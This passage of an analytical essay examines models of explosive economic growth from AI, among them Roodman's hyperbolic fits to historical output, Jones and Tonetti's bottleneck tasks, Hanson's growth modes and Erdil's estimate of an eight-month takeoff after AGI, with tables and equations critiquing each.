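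$$g = s\,Y^{\omega} - d,$$

in suitable units, where $d$ is the rate at which capital wears out. This is the hyperbolic law with losses, and $\omega$ plays the part of $B$. The result depends on the assumption that enough data would eventually let a machine do any task.

### Bottleneck tasks

In 1967, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Machines made food so cheap, for example, that agriculture is now a tiny part of rich economies. Growth then depends increasingly on work that is essential and hard to improve, such as nursing, which a hospital would still need even if it had unlimited diagnostic software.

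How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The equation $Y = AK^{\gamma}$ assumes an elasticity of 1, so income shares never change. If the elasticity is below 1, output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

Jones and Tonetti think the elasticity is about 0.3. One piece of evidence is that computing power has become much more plentiful since 2000, yet the share of income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and by their calculation, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by at most 2% if the elasticity were 0.5 or less. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise output by only 18%.

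That 18% doesn't include any work the displaced workers do next. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the same production function would give a gain of nearly 50%. Spread over ten years, this would add about four percentage points to annual growth, which is large by ordinary standards but far below explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the gains become very large when few tasks are left. With an elasticity of 0.5, and with all labour and capital free to move to the remaining 10% of tasks, output would rise a hundredfold, or 26% a year over 20 years. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it would rise 27-fold, or 18% a year over the same period. The lower elasticity seems better supported, because the studies that Erdil and Besiroglu rely on measure substitution between capital and labour as a whole. This measure includes firms switching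 tasks from people to machines, so it overstates how well one task can replace another.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the path of growth. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. This faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the real rate. Both simulations rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated in each year, and Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

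So bottlenecks can delay an explosion for decades without ruling it out. Jones reaches a similar view in his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) interprets the essay as a case for modest effects in the medium term. Growth after that depends on whether there is any essential work that people will always do. Jones and Tonetti suggest running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as examples. If such work permanently made up 3% of tasks, growth in their model would eventually fall to about 0.5% a year.

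### Looking for early signs

If a singularity were close, the economy should already show some signs of it. In a 2021 paper, William Nordhaus looked for signs such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising capital share of income. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti. But a rising share is ambiguous, since it can also precede a long period of slow growth.

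Nordhaus's tests are good evidence against an explosion already under way, but weak evidence about one that would begin after much more automation. In his model, an explosion requires capital and labour to be good substitutes, so one can check whether they are. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, they can be poor substitutes for a long time, and the explosion still comes once firms have automated enough tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy heading for infinite output and one heading for near-stagnation look the same for 75 years.

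### Land and energy

AI workers would need electricity and land for their machines. If such fixed inputs kept a 10% share of production, $B$ would be 0.15 instead of 0.2, a modest change. A hard limit on these inputs would matter more. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, estimates that energy use could rise about 1,000-fold and built-up land about 100-fold, and concludes that neither is likely to block explosive growth.

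With $B = 0.2$, a 100-fold rise in output multiplies the growth rate by only 2.5, from 3% to 7.5%, and a 1,000-fold rise takes it to 12%. Unless people learned to use much less land and energy per unit of output, the economy would reach the limits on both long before its size alone produced 30% growth. If automation had already raised growth to 15%, however, a 32-fold rise in output would be enough to double it to 30%. Land and energy therefore leave enough room for this acceleration only if growth jumps at the start.

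### The knife-edge objection

In the model above, a singularity occurs for every value of $\gamma$ above two thirds, whereas steady exponential growth with a fixed population requires $\lambda$ to equal $\beta(1-\gamma)$ exactly. The model therefore doesn't support the criticism, sometimes made, that explosive growth depends on a knife-edge assumption because a slightly lower return to capital would turn it into ordinary growth.

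The objection is more convincing when applied to the measurements. If ideas got harder to find twice as fast ($\beta = 6$), the fixed inputs would need a share below one sixth, and $B$ at full automation would fall to 0.125. AI might not escape this problem by being a better researcher. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond, because a researcher's skill does not change which ideas there are to find.

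In Jones and Tonetti's model, long-run growth is very sensitive to a single number that combines the returns to ideas and automation. Their estimate of this number, based on past American business, is 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19% a year if the population grows by 1%. At 0.90, growth would be 9%, and anywhere above 1 there would be a singularity. No one can measure the returns to research precisely enough to tell these cases apart. But growth approaches its long-run rate so slowly in their simulation that it is still only 2.5% in 2075.

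## How well the equation fits ten thousand years of world output

Statisticians have measured world output for less than a century, so any claim that it grew hyperbolically depends on reconstructions of earlier output. The first claim of hyperbolic growth to become famous was about population, and it implied a singularity in November 2026.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the values they obtained. With population $N$ in billions and $t$ in calendar years, their curve is

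$$N(t) = \frac{179}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

The exponent is $1/B$, so $B$ was almost exactly 1. The singularity falls in mid-November 2026, but the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in an interview in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday. The estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

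The table compares the curve with the population figures that Roodman uses, taking the middle of each year.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Curve (billions) | Curve compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.04 | 2.81 | 8% too low |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.31 | 10% too low |
| 1980 | 4.44 | 4.01 | 10% too low |
| 1990 | 5.27 | 5.10 | 3% too low |
| 2000 | 6.08 | 7.01 | 15% too high |
| 2010 | 6.87 | 11.2 | 64% too high |
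| 2019 | 7.62 | 24.8 | more than three times too high |

For three decades the forecast, now remembered as absurd, was if anything too low. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation became less accurate from around 1993, and on these figures actual population did fall below the curve between 1992 and 1993. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* instead dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s.

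Both dates make sense because the population's growth rate fell below the curve's long before its size did. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the curve gave only 1.7%. By about 1974, actual growth had fallen below the curve's rate, which was still rising. But the population was then about 12% larger than the curve implied, and that gap took nearly twenty years to close.

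The forecast curve passed 8 billion people in 2003, with growth above 4% a year. Actual growth had halved by 2020, when the forecast had it rising rapidly, so the margin of error can't explain the miss. Cohen attributes the slowdown to people choosing to have fewer children.

Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster and says that he never expected the singularity. In Rocha's reading, von Foerster's larger point was that people adapt, so extrapolating their past behaviour eventually fails. The equation predicted population well for thirty years after publication, a much better record than most forecasts have. Even so, nobody could have foreseen the failure from that record, because it was caused by a change in behaviour that could not be detected in earlier population totals.

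Later work also questions whether the curve fits the earlier centuries. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that population first grew exponentially, then somewhat faster, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) reaches the same result. It extrapolates the hyperbola to a singularity in 2030 and also fits an alternative curve in which population peaks that year instead of becoming infinite.

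### From population to output

Kremer's 1993 estimate also used population, but he fitted growth rates. For each pair of dates in a series going back a million years, he tested how well the population at the first date explained growth until the second. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to the population totals, where the curve can look close simply because it and the totals both rise steeply. Using data up to 1960, which leave out nearly all of the fall in fertility, he estimated $B$ at 1.22, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.11. Another regression in his paper gave 1.03.

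Roodman preferred output to population because he considered output a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 prices, or $1.6 billion in all. It ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion.

The population figures up to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. They defended their early numbers by writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published series rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because historians of population have copied and adjusted each other's figures for decades.

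The income data are worse than the population data. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person drops slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think European survivors became richer. Over the whole period to 1500, income per person rises by only about half while population rises more than a hundredfold, so the output series before 1500 mostly tracks population.

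To reflect the uncertainty, he took error margins from a database of historical land use. They are 1% for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. As a result, the oldest observations count about a third as much as modern ones.

### Adding chance to the equation

A smooth hyperbola has no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman adds them to the hyperbolic law with losses:

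$$\frac{dY}{Y} = \left(r\,Y^{B} - d\right)dt + \sigma\,Y^{B/2}\,dW.$$

The first term on the right is the growth rate from the earlier version of the law, where $d$ is the fraction of output lost each year. The second term adds chance through $dW$, a fresh random shock at every instant that is as likely to be good as bad, and $\sigma$ sets how large the shocks are. A shock has lasting effects because it changes $Y$, and all later growth depends on $Y$. For example, if someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, output is higher, so growth is faster and all later growth happens sooner.

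Kremer used nonlinear least squares, the usual way of fitting a growth law. It finds the parameters that minimize the sum of squared gaps between predicted and actual growth, treating each gap as a separate error added at the end. This is inconsistent when intervals differ in length. Even if the method were exactly right for five-year intervals, a good shock in the first five years would raise output and therefore speed up growth in the next five, making large deviations over ten years more common than the method assumes. Roodman's intervals range from nine years to 5,000, so the problem is substantial. His equation avoids it by building up every interval from the same tiny steps.

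He compared the two methods on simulated histories with a true $B$ of 0.552. The least squares estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for his own method. Because he generated these histories with his own equation, the test shows how much precision his method adds if the equation is right, but not whether it is right.

He chose the factor $Y^{B/2}$ mainly because it lets him calculate the probabilities exactly, but it makes the fitted economy far more volatile than the modern one. With his fitted values, the standard deviation of a year's shocks is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE and 10% in 2019. In his own data, world growth in every year since 1950 lies between −0.7% and 7.3%.

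### The estimates

Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the series. He calls output reaching infinity an "explosion", and the median explosion year is the year by which half of the possible paths from 2019 have exploded.

| Series starts | Data after 1950 | $B$ (standard error) | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
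| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |

He mildly prefers the last version, which gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047. It leaves out the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. It also avoids annual data, in which booms and recessions partly cancel out and could make growth seem less responsive to size than it is.

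These choices are reasonable, but they matter at least as much as the uncertainty that the standard error measures within one version of the analysis. Replacing the ten-year data with annual data for the same history lowers $B$ by 0.12 and delays the median by 26 years.

In every version, exponential growth fits significantly worse. Under the preferred fit, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in $10^{69}$. That figure holds only if the equation is correct, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far larger than $10^{-69}$, so the figure is useless as a real-world probability.

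Roodman also fit the equation to other series. For world population, $B$ is 0.56, almost the same as for output and about half of Kremer's figure. The median explosion doesn't come until 2175, presumably because fertility has fallen. The equation fits income per person badly, because income hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose rapidly. Reproducing this pattern takes a $B$ of 1.7, and with that $B$, the typical path starting from the income of 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE.

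The fit to the longest output series has a similar defect. The fitted equation gives a 98% chance that humanity's output, starting a million years ago, eventually falls to zero. Our ancestors may have been very lucky, but it seems likelier that, as Roodman suggests, one equation with one variable can't describe both the near-stasis before farming and what followed.

### Where the fit fails

The preferred fit looks excellent on a graph, where actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE. But staying near the middle is not a very demanding test, because the simulated histories vary so much. Of the twenty that Roodman shows, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still have not exploded by 5000 CE.

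Predicting each observation from the ones before it is more informative. Roodman fitted the equation to data up to 1700 and simulated output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, adding the newer data each time, and actual output was above the 90th percentile both times. If the equation were right, successive observations would be high or low independently. Three such high results in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a real break with the past, although it looks like a small fluctuation on a logarithmic graph of ten thousand years.

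The equation errs in the other direction for recent decades. When Roodman fits it to all the data, each observation from 1960 onwards falls lower in its predicted range than the one before. The next table shows why. Its right-hand column gives the typical growth that his preferred parameters imply, given actual output at the start of each period.

| Period | Actual growth per year | Typical growth in the fitted equation |
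|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 6.7% |

The postwar boom was far faster than the fitted equation would suggest, so for a while the economy could slow down without falling behind the equation's predictions. Since the 1980s it has fallen further and further behind them. Output in 2019 was nearly nine times its 1960 level, which with a $B$ of 0.55 should have more than tripled the growth rate, but growth was lower in 2019 than in 1960.

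The equation's modern shocks are too large, which makes this failure look milder than it is. If an ordinary year's shock could be 10% of output, a decade of growth three percentage points below the typical rate would be only moderately unlucky. With shocks as small as the real ones, such a decade would be very hard to attribute to chance.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (1998) interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, which he calls modes, separated by jumps in the growth rate. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry once that mode has fully taken over. On this reading, steady growth is normal, and a century without acceleration needs no special explanation.

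He combines an old mode $x$ and a new mode $y$ with the formula

$$Y = \left(x^{a} + y^{a}\right)^{1/a}.$$

If $a$ is 1, output is the sum of the two. A large $a$ gives a sudden switch to whichever is bigger, and an $a$ near zero gives a very gradual switch. He estimates that $a$ was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and replaced it, while industry and farming helped each other grow.

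Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. This comparison favors his curve because it has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has three. A better test is to fit a curve to part of the data and check how well it predicts the rest. Using only figures up to 1900, a simpler version of his curve that adds up four exponentials implied that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred version implied 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

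The slowdown is also a problem for his preferred version, in which industry overtakes the older mode in 2020. Under the formula above, the economy's growth rate at that point is the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year, and should then keep rising towards 11.6%. World growth in the 2010s was 3.6% a year.

Hanson's forecast is more extreme than anything in Roodman's equation before its last few years. Each new mode in the preferred version grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If that happened again, output would double every one to three weeks. The timing depends on how he measures the length of a mode. Two of his estimated dates, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he made them, and the others run from 2067 to 2120. The size of the jump is estimated from three earlier jumps, which are too few to rely on, and he gets the first only by treating the growth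 of animal brains as an economic mode.

His account implies a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, whereas a hyperbola with a $B$ near 0.5 implies a slow one. Even if the next mode arrived as gradually as industry did, relative to its own growth rate, its contribution to growth would more than quadruple every year. Output would then double within a single year before it had completed a four-year doubling. Expecting a slow takeoff because growth has always been hyperbolic is therefore justified only if the hyperbola fits the record better than the modes do, and it doesn't clearly fit better. The two accounts are still partly compatible, since, as Roodman points out, an endless series of ever-faster modes would also take output to infinity at a finite date.

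### How much depends on the ancient numbers

Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that estimates of growth before the modern era are too poor to support a hyperbola. He says that growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that we can say very little with confidence about whether it was rising before then.

Roodman tested whether errors in the ancient data would matter. He lowered every figure by an amount that reflected its uncertainty, cutting the oldest by nearly two thirds and the newest hardly at all, and then raised them all in the same way. $B$ stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median explosion year between 2043 and 2050. The results therefore change little if scholars have overestimated or underestimated the whole ancient economy. He didn't test for errors in the pattern, with one millennium too high and the next too low, which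 would create or hide an acceleration.

A rough calculation shows how much the pattern matters. If growth was $g_1$ when output was $Y_1$, and $g_2$ when output was $Y_2$, the pure hyperbolic law implies

$$B = \frac{\ln(g_2/g_1)}{\ln(Y_2/Y_1)}.$$

The table applies this to Roodman's series, using output in the middle of each period.

| Periods compared | Rise in output | Yearly growth | Implied $B$ |
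|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE and 1500–1700 | 183-fold | 0.005% to 0.19% | 0.7 |
| 4000–3000 BCE and 1500–1700 | 80-fold | 0.07% to 0.19% | 0.2 |
| 1500–1700 and the 1960s | 33-fold | 0.19% to 5.0% | 0.9 |
| The 1960s and the 2010s | 6-fold | 5.0% to 3.6% | −0.2 |

The first two rows end at the same point, but $B$ is more than three times as large in one as in the other. The difference comes from the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, which depends on the atlas's figures of 4 million people at the start and 5 million at the end. If the true number at the start were 3 million, growth in that period would be more than twice as high. Garfinkel's objection is right about this part of the record, because we can't tell from it whether the acceleration before 1700 was strong or weak.

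The modern figures are much better, and the acceleration between 1700 and the 1960s is far too large for any plausible error to explain. But this doesn't show that one value of $B$ fits the whole series. Comparing 1500–1700 directly with the 2010s gives a $B$ of 0.56, almost exactly Roodman's estimate, but that averages over a period when growth rose nearly in proportion to output and a later one when growth fell as output rose. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that what matters is whether $B$ is above zero, which it is on average since 1500–1700 but not over the last sixty years.

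### Why 2047 is not a forecast

Davidson takes the long-run record seriously, but he doesn't treat Roodman's dates as forecasts either, for two main reasons. First, the equation predicts growth from the current size of the economy alone, so it makes no difference whether growth has been speeding up or slowing down for fifty years. As a result, growth on the fitted path starts at about twice the actual rate. Second, extra output no longer leads to extra people.

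Roodman's partial answer is that history contains other slowdowns, each of which ended in a burst of innovation. His data show a long one, with output growing by about 0.13% a year in the last millennium BCE but only 0.04% a year in the first millennium CE, although the economy was larger. An observer in the year 900 who concluded that acceleration was over would have been wrong. But that slowdown lasted for most of a thousand years, so the precedent weakens the case for a date of 2047 as much as the case for permanently steady growth.

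The predicted date has also moved later as newer data were included. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, 31 years away. With data to 2019, it was 2047, 28 years away. With De Long's alternative estimates of past output, the series ending in 2000 gave a median of 2022.

Data on American research since 1930 give another reason to doubt that a $B$ of 0.55 applies now. In an economy where all inputs can be accumulated and a fixed share of output pays for research, $B$ equals $1/(2-\varphi)$. Here $\varphi$ is zero if research stays equally productive as technology advances, and negative if ideas get harder to find. Roodman's estimate of $B$ implies a $\varphi$ of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so over ten thousand years ideas did not clearly get harder to find. But when he adapts the work of Bloom and colleagues on the American data, he gets a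 $\varphi$ of −3, which corresponds to a $B$ of 0.2.

Both figures could be correct for their own periods. He infers the historical one from the growth of output without observing any research, so it has all the weaknesses of the ancient data. The American one covers less than a century in a single country, but it comes from comparing research spending with results. For an economy that restarts the loop with machines in this century, 0.2 seems the better starting point.

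## A model in which AGI starts the hyperbolic growth

Long-run historical data describe an economy in which people do the work. If AI did the work instead, growth might accelerate much faster, but these data are little help in estimating how much faster. The Metaculus essay *Hyperbolic takeoff* instead uses what companies were spending on AI and earning from it in 2021. Its best-known result is that output would become infinite about eight months after AGI arrived.

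Ege Erdil wrote the essay for a contest that ran from 8 February to 16 April 2022, according to Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest* (2022), and it was one of the winners. He and Besiroglu published their review of explosive growth a year later.

### Growth before and after AGI

The model's two main quantities are $x$, the yearly output that AI systems can generate, and $f$, the amount people spend each year on improving AI. Erdil measures both in units of world output at the time of writing, so an $f$ of 0.001 means about $100 billion a year. Because the unit stays fixed, $f$ is a share of world output only at the start. If the economy became ten times larger and people spent a fifth of it on improving AI, $f$ would be 2.

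Before AGI, AI output grows according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r f^{1+B}.$$

AI output $x$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side because Erdil assumes that human effort limits AI progress. AI tools help researchers without replacing them, so better AI does not by itself speed up AI progress. If annual spending stays constant, AI output grows linearly. If spending rises by a steady percentage each year, the growth rate of AI output eventually reaches $1+B$ times that of spending, but only as long as spending keeps rising.

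After AGI, the law becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r (x+f)^{1+B}.$$

AI can now do the work that people did, so its output adds to the resources for improving AI. Higher output leads to faster improvement, which leads to higher output. If $f$ is constant, the sum $z = x+f$ obeys $dz/dt = r z^{1+B}$. This is the plain hyperbolic law, so the earlier formulas for doubling times and the date of the singularity apply to $z$.

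Erdil uses the same $r$ and $B$ in both laws. He measures how well human spending improves AI today and assumes that AI's own output would improve it equally well, which lets him estimate the speed of self-improving AI without observing any. He sets $B$ to 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate for world output. Applied to AI spending, this value means that doubling the budget multiplies the yearly gain by 2.8. The essay gives no evidence from the AI industry for this strong assumption.

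### Estimating the rate constant

With $B$ fixed, one year's revenue gain and one year's investment are enough to calculate $r$. Erdil uses $50 billion for AI revenue in 2021, $60 billion for 2022, and $100 billion for investment in 2021. The revenue figures are based on the research firm Gartner's estimates of the AI software market. The investment figure is rougher. One of his sources puts total AI investment at $36 billion in 2020 and $77.5 billion in 2021, while another puts investment in AI start-ups alone at over $75 billion in 2020.

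As fractions of a $100 trillion world economy, the revenue gain is $10^{-4}$ and investment is $10^{-3}$. Therefore

$$10^{-4} \approx r \times (10^{-3})^{1.5} = r \times 10^{-4.5},$$

and $r$ is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3 per year.

For comparison, Erdil converts Roodman's fit to the same units. Roodman's estimate from the full million-year series is a rate constant of 0.000149 and a $B$ of 0.518, with output in billions of dollars. World output in 2019 was 73,600 billion, so with that as the unit the rate constant is

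$$0.000149 \times 73{,}600^{0.518} \approx 0.05.$$

This is 5% growth a year at the 2019 level of output. The rate constant for AI is about 60 times as large, so an AI economy the size of today's whole economy would grow by 300% a year. It would also go through the same acceleration in a sixtieth of the time, so a hyperbola that takes 40 years to reach its singularity at the historical rate constant would take eight months at the AI rate constant.

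Most of the factor of 60 comes from the assumed exponent. In 2021 a dollar of AI investment came with a rise of 10 cents in yearly AI revenue. Calculating $r$ requires extrapolating from AI spending of 0.1% of world output to 100%. With a $B$ of 0.5, this thousandfold increase makes each dollar about 32 times as productive, so $r$ is 0.1 multiplied by 32, or about 3.2. The 10 cents that Erdil observed is only twice the 5 cents that a dollar of output adds in Roodman's fit. It is also not unusual for an investment, since the world invests about a quarter of its output, by Roodman's figure, and grows by about 3% a year, which means an average dollar of investment comes with about 12 cents of extra output.

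### Eight months to a singularity

Erdil's headline case is AGI that arrives today, with all of world output going into improving it from that moment. The starting value $x_0$, which stands for the sum of $x$ and $f$, is then 1. The time to the singularity is

$$t_s = \frac{x_0^{-B}}{B\,r} = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 3} = \frac{2}{3}\text{ of a year},$$

or eight months. World output along the way is $(1 - 3t/2)^{-2}$, which reaches 2 when

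$$t = \frac{2-\sqrt{2}}{3} \approx 0.2 \text{ years}.$$

The first doubling therefore takes about 70 days. Output has quadrupled after four months, halfway to the singularity.

Erdil treats the eight-month figure as moderately strong evidence against takeoffs of about a month, provided that AGI comes soon. He argues that the case already assumes the conditions most favourable to speed, since the switch to the second law is instantaneous and spending is at its maximum. This argument is fair if $r$ is about 3. Finishing in one month from the same starting point would require an $r$ of 24.

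But $r$ is only as reliable as the exponent used to calculate it, so the next table repeats the calculation, including the estimate of $r$ from the 2021 figures, for other values of $B$.

| $B$ | $r$ from the 2021 figures | Time to singularity with $x_0 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 12.6 years |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 19 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.6 months |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 3.2 months |

Changing $B$ by 0.1 changes the answer by more than a factor of two. At 0.2, the value that seemed most suitable for an economy that restarts the old feedback loop with machines, the same data give more than twelve years. Erdil allows for uncertainty in both $B$ and $r$ but draws them independently, even though the 2021 figures imply a much lower $r$ if $B$ is lower than he thinks.

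### Spending less than the whole world economy

Nobody could really spend all of world output on AI. Erdil points out that an attempt to do so would drive up the prices of chips, electricity and skilled labour, so that the money would buy much less than expected. He thinks the practical maximum is 10 to 20% of world output. With $r = 3$ and $B = 0.5$, the time to the singularity is

$$t_s = \frac{2}{3\sqrt{x_0}} \text{ years},$$

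so a hundredth of the resources makes the wait ten times as long.

| Starting value $x_0$ | What it corresponds to | First doubling of $x_0$ | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of world output | 70 days | 8 months |
| 0.2 | Erdil's upper limit | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| 0.1 | his lower limit | 7 months | 2.1 years |
| 0.067 | his median share | 9 months | 2.6 years |
| 0.015 | about ten times the 2022 level | 1.6 years | 5.4 years |
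| 0.0016 | AI revenue and investment in 2022 | 4.9 years | 17 years |

In the last row, nobody changes their spending when AGI arrives. The yearly gain in AI output would only double at first, and the singularity would be 17 years away. So the eight-month case is fast largely because spending on AI suddenly increases. That increase is a decision by companies and governments, and it needs its own explanation.

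Even in the middle rows, the change is very abrupt. If $x_0$ is 0.067 and the rest of the economy keeps growing at 3% a year, world output would double in about 1.9 years. A one-year doubling would begin about a year after AGI, when output was only about a quarter higher than it had been four years earlier. That is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. This fits the earlier result that when $B$ is 0.5, a fast takeoff requires $r$ to jump about fourteenfold, since here it jumps sixtyfold.

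The limit on spending also raises a problem that the essay doesn't deal with. Erdil applies the 10 to 20% limit to the starting value only. After that, the law puts every unit of AI output back into improving AI, and AI output soon makes up nearly the whole economy. If rising input prices prevent people from spending more than a fifth of world output on AI at the start, they might well do so later too. With a constant share $q$ of all output going into AI improvement, the law for world output $Y$ would be

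$$\frac{dY}{dt} = r\,(qY)^{1+B},$$

and the time to the singularity from today's output would be $1/(B\,r\,q^{1+B})$. For a share of 20% that is 7.5 years, with growth of 27% a year at the start. For 6.7% it is 38 years, with growth of 5% at the start, hardly different from the postwar boom. Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether AI can make its own chips, power stations and factories without running into the shortages that limit spending now.

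### Why a later AGI would mean a faster takeoff

Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* describes the essay's finding as a wait of about three months between the widespread deployment of AI and a radical transformation of the economy. This is the median of a simulation in which Erdil draws four quantities at random:

| Quantity | Median | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | 0.5 | plus or minus 0.1 |
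| $r$ | 3 | a factor of 3 either way |
| World output when AGI arrives, compared with 2022 | 90 times | a factor of 12 either way |
| Share of it spent on improving AI | 6.7% | a factor of 3 either way |

The starting value is the product of the last two. At the medians, it is about six times the world economy of 2022, and the formula gives a takeoff time of 3.3 months. A quarter of the simulated takeoffs take less than about a month, and a quarter take more than about a year.

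The three-month figure therefore assumes that AGI arrives in a world 90 times as rich as that of 2022. At 3% growth a year, the economy would take about 150 years to grow that large. With world output at its 2022 level and the same median share, the formula gives 2.6 years, and the middle half of outcomes runs from about one year to six. These figures are more appropriate than the three months if AGI is expected within the next decade.

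Erdil put AGI so far away because of an estimate in another of his winning essays from the same contest. There he used past changes in growth to estimate that the world economy had a median of about ten doublings left before growth sped up again. He argued that expecting this within about 20 years required evidence about six times as likely to appear if that view was right as if it was wrong, and that progress in AI had not yet provided it. Forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI much earlier. When he used their dates, the median takeoff time rose to one year, with quartiles of four months and three years.

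He concludes from this difference that, other things being equal, a later AGI means a faster takeoff, because a larger economy can put more resources into AI from the first day. With $B = 0.5$, each doubling of world output before AGI shortens the takeoff by 29%. One doubling would cut the takeoff from 2.6 years to 1.8, but an economy growing at 3% takes 23 years to double, so the singularity still comes later.

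However, $r$ may be related to how long AGI takes to arrive. The most obvious reason for AGI to take another 150 years is that AI is harder to improve than it looks, in which case $r$ should be lower too. Erdil draws $r$ and the size of the economy independently, so his simulation includes many worlds where people take 150 years to build AGI and the AGI then improves itself quickly. Linking the two variables would weaken the effect and might reverse it.

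### Objections from readers

One reader objected to Erdil's estimate that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost between $100 million and $1 billion in total. Erdil had applied Ajeya Cotra's rule that a project costs 10 to 100 times as much as its final training run. The reader put the true cost at about $20 million, arguing that the final run accounted for most of the computing because researchers had trained a series of tiny models to work out how performance depends on size, then trained the large one once. Erdil replied that the rule was meant to cover researchers' time as well. At $200 an hour, $20 million would pay a team of 100 for only about 120 days, which seemed too little to him. He conceded that the reader probably knew more about it.

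The dispute doesn't directly affect the estimate of $r$, which uses investment in the whole field. Erdil defended this choice by arguing that each AI company benefits from what the others discover. But the dispute does show how uncertain the inputs are, and errors in the investment figure have a large effect on $r$. If investment in 2021 was $50 billion instead of $100 billion, each dollar achieved more, so $r$ is nearly 9 and the eight months become less than three. Overestimating investment would make takeoff look slower than it would be.

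Another reader asked about Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a computation can run on more processors. If 5% of a job must be done one step at a time, even unlimited processors can't make it more than 20 times as fast. Erdil agreed that the law applies, but answered that researchers had got around such limits before, for example by replacing recurrent neural networks, which process text one word after another, with transformers, which can process a whole passage at once during training. He also argued that his $r$ for AI probably reflects these obstacles already, since it is only one or two orders of magnitude above the historical one. This second answer is weaker than the first, because an $r$ measured when AI spending was 0.1% of world output can't reflect obstacles that appear only when spending is a hundred times larger.

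A third objection was to Erdil's claim that chip production is limited mainly by the people involved in it. A reader pointed out that labour makes up only 20 to 30% of the cost of running a modern chip factory. Erdil replied that a small share of costs doesn't rule out a bottleneck. In the production function economists use most often, labour's share of costs stays at, say, 25% however scarce workers become. If the number of workers is fixed and machines wear out, a company that keeps adding machines eventually spends everything on replacing old ones, and output stops growing even though labour's share is still 25%. The reader accepted this, but the reply assumes that technology doesn't improve. Better machines would raise the level at which output stops growing.

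### Revenue as a measure of AI output

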